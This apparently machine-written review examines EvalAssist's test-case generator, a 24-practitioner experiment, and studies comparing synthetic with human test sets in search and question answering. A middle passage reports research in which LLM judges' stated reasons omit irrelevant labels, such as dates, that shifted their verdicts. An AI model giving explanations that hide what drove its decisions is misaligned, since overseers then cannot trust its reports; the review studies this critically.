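In the printed toxicity example, the prompt for the response sets "Yes" as its target, so the model should write a toxic answer to the billing question. But the answer printed below it explains where to find the billing page, then says that the process can feel "a bit cumbersome" and that the system might be "a little finicky". Most people would label this answer "No", because it complains mildly about a portal and insults nobody.

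The model may have failed to write the kind of example it was asked for. Santillán Cooper and colleagues report that some models refuse to write harmful examples, and a softened answer could be a partial refusal.

The prompt may also be a misprint, though the evidence isn't conclusive. The researchers present these prompts as the ones needed for a borderline case, whose target should be "Potentially Toxic". They list the domain as news media, but the prompts refer to customer support. The reply with the word "dumbass" is also about billing details, so it may be the real "Yes" answer to the same question.

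Under either explanation, someone has to check the label. If the target was "Yes", the answer doesn't match it. If the target was "Potentially Toxic", the answer is still a poor example, because irritation with software is very different from offending a person.

If a user had trusted the target and entered "Yes" as her expected label, the judge would probably have returned "No", and the table would have shown a disagreement. She might then have widened her definition of toxicity until it included mild complaints about software. EvalAssist prevents this by leaving the expected label to the user, as long as she reads each text before choosing. She has to decide for herself on borderline cases, because the target isn't one of her answer options.

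Some newer methods add an automatic check. *BARRED* (2026) describes a way to generate training data for models that enforce custom policies. A generator writes a case close to the boundary for a given label and gives its reasons for that label. Judge models then predict the label over several rounds. In one example from the paper, the policy limits how often an assistant may repeat the same message, and the assistant answers a series of similar questions about betting payouts. Two judges disagreed on the label in the first round, and they still disagreed in the second because both changed their answers.

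A check like this could catch an obvious miss such as the billing answer. But when the judges disagree, the case may be either mislabelled or borderline, so a filter that removed all such cases would also remove many that EvalAssist users want to see.

### What users can and cannot check

In the version Do and colleagues tested, a "View explanation" button opens a window with the judge's explanation and the prompt that produced the test case. Interviewees had asked for both. A user who gets a strange case can look up the target and persona behind it.

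However, Santillán Cooper and colleagues write that the tool hides the description of the borderline option. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, because the full prompt for a borderline case would have to include that description. The papers may describe different versions of the tool, or the window may show only part of the prompt.

If the description is hidden, the user can't check whether it falls between her options. In the toxicity example, the description of "Potentially Toxic" partly overlaps with her "Yes" option. It covers language that "could be interpreted as offensive, controversial, or ambiguous", and "Yes" already covers text that "may be interpreted as offensive, profane or controversial by any culture". Many texts that fit the description would therefore be toxic by her definition. If she could read it, she might notice the overlap and see that her "Yes" option was very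 broad.

She sees only the finished text, so when a supposedly borderline case is easy, she also can't tell whether the description was poor or the model failed to follow a good one. The tool writes a new description in each run, so two batches for the same criterion may also draw the boundary in different places. Showing the description in an editable field would solve most of these problems.

Users of EvalAssist can see the judge's explanation, but it doesn't necessarily show how the judge reached its label. According to Ashktorab and colleagues, the judge first writes a free-form assessment of the text. The software then calculates how probable each answer option is as the model's next words and selects the most probable one. A separate prompt condenses the assessment into the explanation the user reads. The assessment can influence the label, but the label doesn't have to follow from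 it, and the explanation can omit something that affected the label.

The order of the answer options is one such influence. EvalAssist repeats each judgement with the options in a different order and warns the user if the result changes. In the 2024 study, these warnings appeared in 35% of evaluations. An explanation based on the content of the text would not reveal this influence.

There is direct evidence that LLM judges' explanations omit factors that influence their choices. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six models compare pairs of answers carrying irrelevant labels, such as a date of 1950 on one and 2025 on the other, then swapped the labels without changing the answers. On 100 pairs of answers to factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B chose the first answer 37 percentage points more often when it had the newer date, but never mentioned the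 dates in its reasons. *The Silent Judge* (2025) had earlier reported that labels influenced judges' choices without being mentioned in their explanations.

Two of the other models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B, mentioned the dates in roughly half of their explanations for these questions. Their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points, so mentioning the dates did not remove their influence. The size of the effect may differ in EvalAssist, because the experiment used pairwise comparison and asked for a verdict with a short reason, while EvalAssist's judge writes a longer assessment before it picks a label.

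Writing the assessment first may not be enough to prevent what Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) call rationalization bias, in which explanations sound convincing but cite features that did not cause the decision. Their paper, *Faithful or Fabricated?*, compared judges' rankings and explanations for the same summaries under true, false and meaningless labels. The labels had much less effect when the judge first wrote notes on each quality, with supporting passages from the source, and then had to score the summaries from those notes alone. In EvalAssist, by contrast, the text and the criterion are still in the conversation when the judge picks a label.

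Users can test an explanation with the inline editor. If the judge labels a text as biased and gives one phrase as the reason, the user can replace that phrase and see whether the label changes. An unchanged label suggests that the phrase wasn't decisive, although the text may contain other signs of bias.

Such tests are worthwhile because explanations affect people's own labels. One participant in the 2024 study thought the judge had been more accurate and had revealed gaps in a quick first assessment. Changing the expected label is reasonable then. But if a user changes a label because of a persuasive but mistaken explanation, agreement also rises, even though the criterion hasn't improved.

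### Formatting failures and a five-person pilot

The generator needs output in JSON, a structured format that software can read, and some models make formatting mistakes. Santillán Cooper and colleagues had six models each generate ten borderline cases. The criterion was whether a response gave a temperature in both Fahrenheit and Celsius. Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and DeepSeek V3 had no failures, Granite 3.3 8B had one and GPT-4o had two. Mixtral Large failed four times because it added comments, which JSON doesn't allow. Running the request again often fixes the problem.

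Ten attempts per model are too few for a reliable ranking. A model that fails 26% of the time would still complete ten attempts without a failure about 5% of the time, since 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05. The test used a harmless criterion, so it doesn't measure how often models would refuse to write toxic or biased text. The researchers also didn't report how many of the correctly formatted cases were borderline.

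They also ran a pilot with five people, who thought aloud while judging outputs for bias, politeness, coherence or toxicity. Three used EvalAssist without the generator, and two tried it both with and without. Many struggled to invent test cases on the spot, and choosing from a dataset written by people took a lot of reading. One participant found the generator "less cognitively demanding and more effective".

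The researchers call this initial evidence that users preferred the generator, but only two people could compare. The pilot also didn't measure whether anyone's criteria improved. Do and colleagues looked at preference, workload and the quality of the criteria in their larger experiment with 24 practitioners.

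## The 24-practitioner experiment: generated cases against manual ones

The main test of EvalAssist's generator compared it with writing or choosing test cases by hand. Do and colleagues asked 24 practitioners to refine one criterion with the generator and another without it. Most preferred the generator and tried more cases with it, but their finished criteria matched their own labels about equally well either way. The researchers conclude that generated cases were as effective as manual ones, but the results are also compatible with the generator being modestly worse or slightly better.

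The paper came out as a preprint in November 2025. *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Do's web page about the project, cites that version and no later one.

### Two versions and two tasks

All 24 participants evaluated text as part of their work at one large technology company, apparently the researchers' own. They lived in seven countries, and 13 of them worked in software development. Nine rated themselves advanced or expert at using AI tools to evaluate data, while seven had little or no experience. Nineteen didn't know EvalAssist.

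Before the session, each participant labelled 20 short texts for bias and 20 for politeness, to be used as held-out cases. In a video call of about 80 minutes, participants then learned to use EvalAssist and refined a criterion for each quality, one with the generator and one without. The bias criterion was for sorting sentences from news articles into "Biased" and "Non-biased", and the politeness criterion was for sorting requests into "Polite", "Neutral" and "Impolite". The researchers varied whether participants used the generator first or second, and which task they used it for.

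The experiment used bias and politeness tasks because people disagree about both, the texts are quick to read, and labelled public datasets already exist. Long summaries or medical answers would have taken far more reading, so the findings may not apply to them.

In the manual version, participants had to supply at least one test case themselves. Some people in a six-person pilot had found this hard and asked for examples, so the researchers offered ten real texts from the public datasets, with a balanced mix of labels. Thirteen participants used these texts, and the other 11 wrote their own cases. Offering the texts made the manual version a stronger baseline than it would be in many real projects.

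Llama 3.3 70B wrote the generated cases and also judged every case in both versions. The researchers picked it because it was fast and had performed reasonably well at both tasks in early trials.

### Why most participants preferred the generator

Twenty of the 24 participants (83%) preferred the version with the generator, two preferred the manual version and two had no preference. Eight of them mentioned speed, seven the variety of the cases and six the ability to adjust them. Five said it saved them the work of inventing or finding texts, and three said it gave them ideas they might not have had. The menu of domains and personas also served as a reminder of what to test. "It's easy to forget some of these", one participant said.

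When asked about particular features, 17 people named the panel for generating cases, eight named the inline editor, and only four named borderline cases. One participant used the editor's "Elaborate" button to expand confusing phrases. People using the manual version had less need for this because people generally understand what they have written themselves.

Of the two who preferred the manual version, one wanted to write cases that the tool might not have generated, and the other chose from the ten real texts to see how the judge would handle "real-life examples". The two who had no preference both thought the methods worked well together.

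A majority of 20 to 2 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the setting may have inflated it. Participants gave their opinions in interviews with the researchers, who seem to have been their colleagues, and most had just seen the tool for the first time. They might feel differently after a month of reading generated texts. They also had no way of checking during the session whether the generator improved their criteria, so their preference is weak evidence that it did.

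### More cases and more reading

The main measurements below are averages per participant, with standard deviations in brackets.

| | With generator | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases tried | 9.08 (4.99) | 5.21 (2.04) |
| Words per case | 32.21 (13.23) | 16.24 (4.62) |
| Agreement with the judge on participants' own cases | 0.85 (0.23) | 0.89 (0.20) |
| Agreement with the judge on held-out cases | 0.57 (0.15) | 0.59 (0.13) |

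Of the 24 practitioners, 20 tried more cases with the generator, two tried fewer and two tried the same number. These counts follow from the Friedman test result of 14.73 that Do and colleagues report. With only two versions, the test depends on how many people had the higher count in each, and only this split fits the result, since (20 − 2)² / 22 ≈ 14.73. By the same reasoning, 21 of the 24 had longer cases with the generator.

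Multiplying the averages gives a rough idea of how much people had to read:

With the generator: 9.08 × 32.21 ≈ 292 words

Manual: 5.21 × 16.24 ≈ 85 words

That is about 3.5 times as much text with the generator. Multiplying two averages gives only an estimate, because people who generated many cases may have chosen shorter ones. The estimate also leaves out any real examples that participants read but didn't use. If the ten examples were as long as the average manual case, someone who read them all would have read about 160 words, and the difference would shrink to less than double.

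The word counts also appear to contain an error. The paper gives 32.21 and 16.24 as both the total number of words per case and the number of different words, with identical standard deviations. They can't both be right, because the paper also reports that different words made up 83% of the average generated case and 88% of the average manual one. If the figures are counts of different words, the totals would be about 39 and 18 words per case. The reading load would then be about 3.7 times as large with the generator, so the error hardly affects the comparison.

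The researchers found no significant difference in how long people took despite the extra reading, but they don't report the times. Participants also rated mental demand, effort and their own success on scales from 1 to 5. The median was 3 for mental demand and effort and 4 for success with both versions, and none of the differences in ratings were significant.

Do and colleagues suggest that each generated case took less effort, but that participants put the saved effort into more and longer cases. This fits the word counts and the similar times, and would explain why five people praised the tool for reducing their workload even though the ratings show no reduction. Participants no longer had to invent or look for texts, but they had more to read and label. Nobody rated the effort per case, so this explanation is an inference.

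The ratings of mental demand leave some doubt about the abstract's stronger claim that the tool added no workload. The odds of a higher rating were about a third as large in the manual version (odds ratio 0.31, 95% confidence interval 0.08 to 1.24), so working without the generator may have felt easier. The interval includes 1, so chance could explain the difference (p = 0.08), but 24 people are too few to rule out a real one.

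The figures for effort contradict each other, so at least one must be wrong and they don't help compare the two versions. The odds ratio of 0.18, with an interval of 0.12 to 0.26, would be strong evidence that the manual version took less effort, but the p-value of 0.22 would mean there is no clear evidence of any difference.

### How varied the generated cases were

Variety was the second most common reason for preferring the generator. But when participants rated how much the cases varied in topic, vocabulary, sentence structure and the labels they should receive, none of the four ratings differed significantly between the two versions.

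One difference appeared when the researchers split the manual version into participants who wrote their own cases and those who picked real examples. Those who wrote their own rated them a median of 3 for variety in sentence structure, while generated cases and real examples each got a median of 4. Someone inventing five sentences in a row will probably build them alike, which could explain the lower rating. But participants chose whether to write or pick, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how critical they were of their own writing.

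EvalAssist offered six domains with five personas each, but participants tried an average of only 1.5 domains and 1.75 personas. Some kept to a subject they knew, or to short texts, to save time. Others deliberately picked one difficult combination. A participant working on bias chose healthcare and the persona of a conspiracy theorist, then tried to generate a text that was *not* biased. One such case may test a criterion better than several easy ones on different subjects.

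People covered the answer options much more thoroughly. In the bias task, they generated cases for an average of 2.92 of the three options, counting "borderline" as one, which means 11 of the 12 people using the generator covered all three. This was probably due largely to the interface, which listed every option and asked for one case of each by default, whereas the menus for domain, persona and length allowed only one choice per run. Do and colleagues propose letting users select several domains and personas at once, which would be an easy way to get more varied cases.

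The experiment's vocabulary measure doesn't show how varied the cases were. It is the share of different words within each case, which was 83% for generated cases and 88% for manual ones. Longer texts repeat common words such as "the" more often, so they tend to score lower even when their vocabulary is equally rich. More importantly, the measure treats each case separately, so ten nearly identical articles could score as well as ten completely different ones.

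That matters because the generator sometimes produced repetitive cases. A participant with nine cases, several of them near copies, may have tested the criterion on no more situations than someone with five manual cases. The researchers could still find out how common this was by comparing the cases within each person's set, using the texts they have.

Participants and researchers also disagreed about the generator's clean prose. Two participants liked the lack of grammatical errors, while Do and colleagues count it as a weakness. Clean texts are easier to read, but a user who refines a politeness criterion only on well-formed requests won't know whether the judge treats "pls fix this asap" as rude or just hurried.

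Ratings of quality, relevance, helpfulness and satisfaction were high for both versions. People who used the real examples rated helpfulness highest, with at least three quarters giving the top rating, but the differences between the three groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

### How participants rewrote their criteria

Do and colleagues identified eight strategies in the logs, interviews and survey answers, including "no change". One person could use several.

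| Strategy | People, with generator | People, manual |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the concept, for example through fairness or factuality | 14 | 15 |
| Describing tone or style | 9 | 8 |
| Listing typical words, such as "please" | 5 | 6 |
| Clarifying borderline or complex cases | 3 | 2 |
| Copying a specific example or focusing on one domain | 1 | 6 |
| Adding rigid rules, such as a length limit | 2 | 6 |
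| Using the judge's explanations | 2 | 0 |
| No change | 5 | 4 |

Most participants spelled out what they meant by bias or politeness, with little difference between the versions. One defined "Biased" as "not strictly factual and expressing an opinion". The clearest differences were that copied examples and rigid rules were more common in the manual version. One person pasted a test case into the description of "Non-biased". Another added a rule about whether a text was "just one sentence lacking additional context". Such a rule might suit the manual cases, which averaged 16 words, but it could easily fail on a full paragraph.

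The researchers think the variety of generated cases discouraged people from relying too much on a single example. That is plausible, but the numbers are small. If nobody copied examples in both versions, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 1 to 6 about one time in eight. For rigid rules, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 2 to 6 more than a quarter of the time. Length may also explain the difference, since a 16-word sentence fits into an option's description more easily than a paragraph does.

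The manual criteria did very slightly better on the held-out cases, although they should have done worse if copied examples and rigid rules had done much harm. The harm may have been too small to detect in 24 people, or the copied examples may have been good ones.

The explanations provide even weaker evidence. Only two people said they had used them to improve a criterion, both while working with the generator. The judge explained its labels in both versions, so the difference doesn't show that seeing how a case was generated helped anyone.

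### Satisfied users and mismatched labels

Participants' median satisfaction with their final criteria was 4 out of 5 with the generator and 5 without it, but the difference wasn't significant. On the cases they had tried themselves, the judge gave the label they expected 85% of the time with the generator and 89% without it.

On the held-out cases, agreement fell to 57% and 59%. Each person had 20 of these per task, so the judge matched about 11.4 labels in one version and 11.8 in the other. That difference is much smaller than the drop from the agreement people saw while refining, which was 28 to 30 percentage points across the two versions.

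A practitioner who exported one of these criteria to label thousands of articles would therefore have been confident in a judge that disagreed with her own earlier labels about four times in ten. Do and colleagues suggest that people were so satisfied because of the "IKEA effect", the tendency to value things more when you have made them yourself. Another, simpler reason is that the agreement they could see was high, and nobody had shown them the score on the held-out cases.

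Agreement on a person's own cases is a poor guide to quality, because anyone can raise it by choosing easy texts. Difficult cases ought to produce disagreements, which show what to fix. The averages imply about 1.4 disagreements per person with the generator (15% of 9.08) and about 0.6 without it (11% of 5.21), if the scores cover the whole task, as the paper's description suggests. The generator may have given people twice as many chances to learn something, but still only one or two each.

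Several things could have caused the drop on held-out cases. The criteria may have overfitted to the few texts people tried. People may also have adjusted their expected labels after seeing the judge's answers, as some did in the 2024 study of EvalAssist. That would have raised agreement only on their own cases. The held-out texts may also have been harder.

Criteria drift is another possibility. Participants labelled the held-out cases before they started refining, so if the session changed their idea of bias, the labels would still reflect the old one. The finished criterion would then score badly even if it captured exactly what they now thought. The data can't separate drift from overfitting, but asking participants to relabel the held-out cases after the session would have helped. Higher agreement with the new labels would probably mean their standards had changed, while agreement still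 near 58% would make overfitting or a limit of the judge more likely.

Some of the disagreement may also be unavoidable, since even a perfect description of someone's views wouldn't match labels they gave inconsistently. The experiment didn't measure how consistent participants were, so the highest achievable score is unknown.

### Are generated cases "as effective"?

The two methods differed by two percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.50). This result is the basis for calling them equally effective, but it isn't evidence that they are. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that a non-significant difference can mean that any real difference is too small to matter, or that the study was too small or its data too variable to detect a difference that matters.

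An equivalence test can tell these situations apart. Researchers first decide how large a difference would matter in practice and set a bound on each side of zero. They then calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference and conclude that the methods are equivalent only if the whole interval lies between the bounds. (The level is 90% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.)

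Do and colleagues set no such bounds, and they don't give a confidence interval for the difference on held-out cases. Their averages and standard deviations are enough for a rough one, if the two sets of 24 scores are treated as coming from different people:

Difference = 0.57 − 0.59 = −0.02

Standard error = √(0.15²/24 + 0.13²/24) ≈ 0.041

95% interval = −0.02 ± 2.01 × 0.041 ≈ −0.10 to 0.06

On this estimate, criteria refined with generated cases could be anywhere from ten points worse to six points better than criteria refined manually. The 90% interval used for an equivalence test runs from about nine points worse to five better, which would fit within bounds of ten points either way but not five. Many users would care about a loss of nine points, which would mean 90 more mismatched labels in every 1,000 texts.

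The calculation is rough because the same people used both versions. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, gives the standard error for paired scores like these:

Standard error = √((SD₁² + SD₂² − 2 × r × SD₁ × SD₂) / N)

Here SD₁ and SD₂ are the two standard deviations, N is the number of people and r is the correlation between each person's two scores. Do and colleagues don't report r. If r were 0.5, the 95% interval would shrink to between eight points worse and four points better.

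The design could also have made r negative, which would widen the interval. Each participant did one task with the generator and the other without it. Chance agreement is more likely with two answer options than with three, so participants who did the bias task with the generator might tend to score higher with it than without it, and the others would show the opposite pattern.

The result of the paper's significance test, which adjusts for the task, implies a standard error of about 0.03. That again gives an interval from about eight points worse to four better. This estimate is loose because the published averages are rounded, and the unrounded difference could be anywhere from one to three points. Equivalence within five points would remain unproven anywhere in that range.

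A sample of 24 was unlikely to show that the two methods were equivalent. By Lakens's formula, a paired study of that size has an 80% chance of showing equivalence only if the equivalence bounds are at least 0.6 standard deviations of the individual differences from zero. In this experiment, that is roughly 9 to 12 percentage points, depending on which standard error is right. Bounds of five points would require between 70 and 135 participants, even if there were no true difference between the methods.

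Adding held-out cases might be cheaper than recruiting so many people. With only 20 texts per task, a score near 58% has a standard error of about 11 points from the random choice of texts, if each match is independent. Scores varied by 13 to 15 points between people, so much of that variation could be noise that more texts would reduce.

The comparison with "hand-crafted" data is weaker still. In the manual version, 13 of the 24 participants used real texts that the researchers had supplied, and only 11 relied entirely on cases they wrote themselves. Do and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups, but with so few people in each, only a very large difference would have shown up.

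The researchers say that their survey statistics are meant only to supplement the interviews because the sample is small. The evidence supports a more limited claim than the one in the abstract. People who used the generator got through more cases in about the same time, and there is no sign that their criteria suffered badly. That may be reason enough for a team with no real examples to use it.

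### Comparisons the experiment left out

Even if generated and manual test cases were shown to be equally effective, we still wouldn't know whether either kind helped. The researchers didn't report how well the criteria agreed with people's labels before refinement. If the first drafts also scored about 58%, neither kind of test case improved the criteria. If EvalAssist's logs of what people did include the first drafts, the researchers could easily score them on the same held-out cases.

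Random guessing, a lower baseline, would match half the labels in the bias task and a third in the politeness task, or about 42% on average, since each version had both tasks in equal numbers. The finished criteria did 15 to 17 points better. But Llama 3.3 could presumably recognize bias and politeness to some extent before anyone defined them, so refinement may account for only part of that margin, or none of it. The nine criteria that people left unchanged would also have made any effect of the test cases look smaller.

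Separate results for the two tasks would also help. A score of 0.57 is poor for a choice between two labels and somewhat better for a choice among three, and the combined average doesn't show which task lowered the score. Kappa would correct for chance in each task, but the paper reports only raw agreement.

The mix of held-out cases could have favoured either version. Some were real texts from the same public datasets as the ten examples, which may have helped the 13 people who used those examples. Others were written by GPT-4.1 Mini, and people who had practised on another model's clean prose may have done better on them. Do and colleagues don't say how many there were of each kind, although agreement on the real texts is what matters to anyone who wants to judge real text.

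Everyone who used the generator in the experiment also had all its features. No group used it without borderline cases, or without the information about how each case came about, so the effect of either feature on the criteria is unknown. Participants liked borderline cases, and some used them to see where the judge separated "Polite" from "Neutral". To find out whether such cases lead to better criteria, the researchers would have to give one group nine clear cases and another group nine cases that mix clear and borderline ones, with the same length and range of subjects.

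### Why more cases may not have been enough

Do and colleagues use sense-making theory to explain why almost twice as many cases didn't lead to measurably better criteria. The theory describes how people gather information, notice a gap in what they know and combine what they have found into a decision. The generator helps users gather information, but it doesn't help them see that, say, three of their four disagreements involve sarcasm, or turn that pattern into a better definition. More cases even make this harder, because there is more to compare.

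They recommend that future tools point out patterns across cases and suggest ways to revise the criterion. They also mention EvalGen, which proposes initial criteria for the user to edit. Either approach could help, although a suggested revision might lead people to accept a standard they wouldn't have chosen.

People used similar strategies in both versions, even when they had more cases, which fits this explanation. But the experiment didn't measure whether anyone overlooked a pattern, and each person had so few disagreements that there may have been no pattern to find. The result could also be due to repetitive cases or a judge that doesn't follow a better definition.

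A follow-up could test these possibilities by giving all participants the same generated cases and showing half of the participants a summary of where the judge disagreed with them. If the summary led to higher agreement on held-out texts, the lack of such help was probably the problem. If it made no difference, the researchers could ask people with plenty of time to write the best criterion they can. If Llama 3.3 still matched only about 58% of their labels, the limit would lie in the judge or the labels, and a better supply of test cases wouldn't raise agreement.

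## Search and question answering: synthetic test sets against human ones

The EvalAssist experiment measured how generated cases affected 24 people's criteria. Researchers in search and question answering have compared synthetic test sets directly with human-made ones, on a larger scale. In several studies from 2025 and 2026, they ran the same systems on both kinds of test set and checked whether the systems ranked in the same order.

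### Measuring whether two rankings agree

Rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) provide an example in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* They had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two reading tests: DROP, which requires counting or arithmetic, and CondaQA, which is about negation. They then tested five models on both the human-written and the generated versions. The CondaQA figures are percentages of correct answers, and the DROP figures measure overlap in wording with the correct answer.

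| | DROP, human | DROP, generated | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 74.3 | 90.9 | 72.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o | 61.7 | 84.8 | 69.8 | 84.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 59.3 | 81.8 | 76.7 | 79.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 57.9 | 75.8 | 70.7 | 76.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.5 | 74.6 | 81.0 | 81.4 |

Kendall's tau looks at every pair of systems:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

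Five systems make ten pairs. On DROP, all ten pairs are in the same order in both versions, so tau is 1, even though every score was 17 to 24 points higher on the generated version. On CondaQA, four pairs keep their order and six change it, so tau is (4 − 6) / 10 = −0.2, where −1 would mean a complete reversal. GPT-4o moves from last place to first.

Spearman's correlation uses the difference d between each system's two ranks, with n systems:

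ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

For CondaQA, the squared rank differences add up to 26, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − 156/120 = −0.3. Tau and ρ usually differ for the same rankings, so their values shouldn't be compared directly. Pearson's correlation uses the scores and measures how closely they follow a straight line, so it can be high even if one test is much easier. For DROP it is 0.94.

These problems were hard to spot by reading the generated questions. Sixteen language-processing researchers often preferred GPT-4 Turbo's questions and edited passages to the human ones because GPT-4 Turbo's followed the instructions more closely.

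### Retrieval settings and language models

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system looks up passages in a collection of documents and gives them to a language model, which writes the answer. Van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, tested such systems on four collections. The two public ones were SQuAD, with crowd-written questions about Wikipedia pages, and ASQA, with ambiguous questions and long answers. The other two came from chatbots at Pega, a software company, and contained real questions with corrected answers. For each collection, they used 94 to 100 human questions and another 100 that GPT-4o wrote from sampled documents, along with reference answers.

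The first experiment kept the language model fixed and varied the retrieval settings. The four systems gave the model up to one, five or ten passages, and one of the two ten-passage systems also accepted weak matches. The human and synthetic rankings agreed fairly well. Averaged over the collections, tau was 0.84 on BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with the reference answer, and 0.67 on two other measures of similarity to that answer.

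Each of these figures is weak evidence on its own, because four systems make only six pairs. A tau of 0.67 means that the two rankings disagree on one pair, and two random rankings would agree at least that well one time in six. The systems were also easy to rank, since those with more passages usually did better on both synthetic and human questions. Similar results across four collections make luck less likely, but the experiment mainly shows that synthetic questions can be used to detect the benefit of more context.

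One measure, context precision, showed almost no agreement between the synthetic and human test sets, with an average tau of 0.08. It uses a language model to rate whether the most relevant passages come first. The top passage was usually enough to answer a synthetic question, so every setting scored well on those. Human questions were often vaguer and tended to need more than one passage.

The second experiment kept the retrieval settings fixed and compared five language models: GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and a small Llama model. This time the rankings differed substantially. Several combinations of collection and measure had a tau near zero or below it, meaning at least as many pairs of models changed order as kept it.

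Van Elburg and colleagues suggest that the synthetic questions were too simple and specific, and that the synthetic test may have been biased towards GPT-4o's style because GPT-4o wrote it. The reference answers can't fully explain the difference in rankings, because the rankings also differed on measures that don't use them. In the first experiment, all four systems used the same model and wrote in a similar style, which may have hidden this bias. The researchers deliberately used a simple generation prompt and didn't filter the questions, so a more careful method might do better.

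Synthetic questions can mislead the choice of retrieval settings too. Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, tested a chatbot for a university faculty in Warsaw on 1,851 questions that Google's Gemini Notebook generated from the faculty's documents. They also collected 322 questions from 89 students in a survey. They measured the share of questions for which the right page appeared among the first five results.

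A hybrid method that combined search by meaning with keyword matching came first on the synthetic questions, with 89.6%, while the same system without keywords scored 84.9%. Only 165 student questions counted towards the scores. The hybrid method found the right page for 87 of them (52.7%) and the version without keywords for 90 (54.5%), which is practically a tie. The hybrid method took 2.7 seconds per question instead of 1.6, so a team that relied on the synthetic test would have chosen a slower system that was no more accurate on the student questions.

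The synthetic questions averaged 15.7 words. The students' questions averaged only 6.8, so keyword search had much less to match. The students also asked about fewer topics. More than a quarter of their questions were about the class schedule, compared with 8% of the synthetic ones. A system that ignored the question and always returned the five most requested pages would have scored 54.5% on the student questions.

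No single page answered the other 157 student questions, often because they needed live or personal information. The generator produced no such questions because it started from the pages. The students may have written more briefly in a survey than they would to a chatbot, but that wouldn't explain why so many of their questions had no matching page.

### Generous labels in search collections

To test a search engine, researchers need queries and labels that show how relevant each document is to each query. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) studies a collection from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. Real users wrote 51 of the collection's 82 queries, GPT-4 wrote 18, and T5, an older model, wrote 13. Human assessors and GPT-4 both labelled the documents from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant).

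Only GPT-4's synthetic queries were longer than real ones, though the study reports this of synthetic queries in general. In an earlier paper on the same queries, Rahmani, Craswell and colleagues (2024) give average lengths of 5.8 words for real queries, 10.7 for GPT-4's and 5.7 for T5's.

GPT-4's labels were about 0.28 points higher than the assessors' on average, mainly because it gave a 1 to many documents that the assessors had marked irrelevant. These higher labels raised the search systems' scores. In a statistical model of the results, switching from human to GPT-4 labels added 0.207 to NDCG and 0.069 to MAP, two measures that run from 0 to 1 and are higher when relevant documents rank near the top. These estimates are for systems that used neither GPT nor T5, with the statistical model's other factors at their baseline values, so the average increase may have been different.

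The evidence that GPT-4's labels favoured systems built on GPT models is weaker. Those systems gained a further 0.032 on MAP, but their extra 0.018 on NDCG wasn't statistically significant. Systems that combined GPT and T5 lost 0.027 on MAP. GPT-4's general leniency therefore affected scores more than any bias towards similar systems.

Synthetic test sets preserved the rankings of systems better than their scores. The 2024 paper reports a tau of 0.8151 between the rankings from real and synthetic queries, both with human labels. The analysis has 5,740 scores, which fits 35 systems, each with 82 queries and two sets of labels. With 35 systems there are 595 pairs, so this tau means that 540 pairs were in the same order in both rankings and 55 were not. According to *STCALIR* (2026), a paper on Algerian legal search, tau ranged from 0.72 to 0.91 in the 2025 study.

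Whether such a ranking is usable can depend on the measure. *NormasTCU* (2026), a study of search in a Brazilian legal collection, also found that a model's relevance labels were too generous. It supports using the labels to compare systems on measures that depend on the order of the results, such as NDCG, but advises against using them with measures that only count the relevant documents among the first ten.

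### Questions generated from documents

Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, compared many more question-writing models, 13 in all. They took 100 passages from each of 12 datasets that already had human questions. Each model first listed topics in a passage that would suit a difficult question, then wrote a question, an answer and an explanation for each topic. A similar range of models answered both the generated and the human questions without seeing the passages.

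When five of the generators together supplied the multiple-choice questions, the Spearman correlation between the models' rankings on synthetic and human questions was 0.907. For open-ended questions it was only 0.610, although the paper states that the format didn't change its findings.

The paper also reports a Pearson correlation of 0.743 between accuracy on the synthetic and human multiple-choice questions, with one data point for each model on each dataset. The percentages themselves could still differ, as they did on DROP. Differences between the datasets may have raised the correlation, because a hard dataset would lower every model's accuracy on both kinds of question.

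For 11 of the 12 datasets, Llama 4 Maverick reworded the human questions to make sense without the passage and added wrong answers where needed. Maverick was the best single generator of multiple-choice questions, with a Spearman correlation of 0.923, so the rewording might have favoured it. However, it stayed at or near the top when two other models did the rewording.

Some generators did badly. The Pearson correlation for multiple-choice questions was 0.276 with GPT-4.1 mini and 0.349 with Phi-4. GPT-4.1 mini wrote long, detailed questions that nearly every model answered correctly. Its Spearman correlation was 0.753, so its questions were much better for ranking models than for measuring their accuracy. Phi-4 also wrote long questions and often included material that wasn't in the passage. Llama 3.2 3B, one of the smallest generators, had a Spearman correlation of only 0.253.

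Majurski and Matuszek suspect that extra detail in a question helps models recall the answer. But length alone doesn't make a question easy. The human questions in CondaQA were longer than the generated ones, yet harder for most models. A generator's general ability is also a poor predictor of its Pearson correlation, which was 0.578 for GPT-4.1 and 0.688 for Gemma 3 12B, a much smaller model.

The researchers also generated questions from textbooks to imitate part of MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult exam-style questions. Of the 120 generated questions they checked by hand, nine had a wrong answer or another serious fault. Even so, the Spearman correlation with the original benchmark was 0.83.

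Rankings also carried over from synthetic to human text better than scores did in a test on library classification. For *SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026), language models wrote nearly 63,000 documents on assigned subjects. The 24 models that sorted these documents by subject ranked similarly on book passages from Project Gutenberg (Spearman correlation 0.870). But for the 21 models with an average score available on both sets, the mean was 0.80 on the synthetic documents and 0.43 on the book passages.

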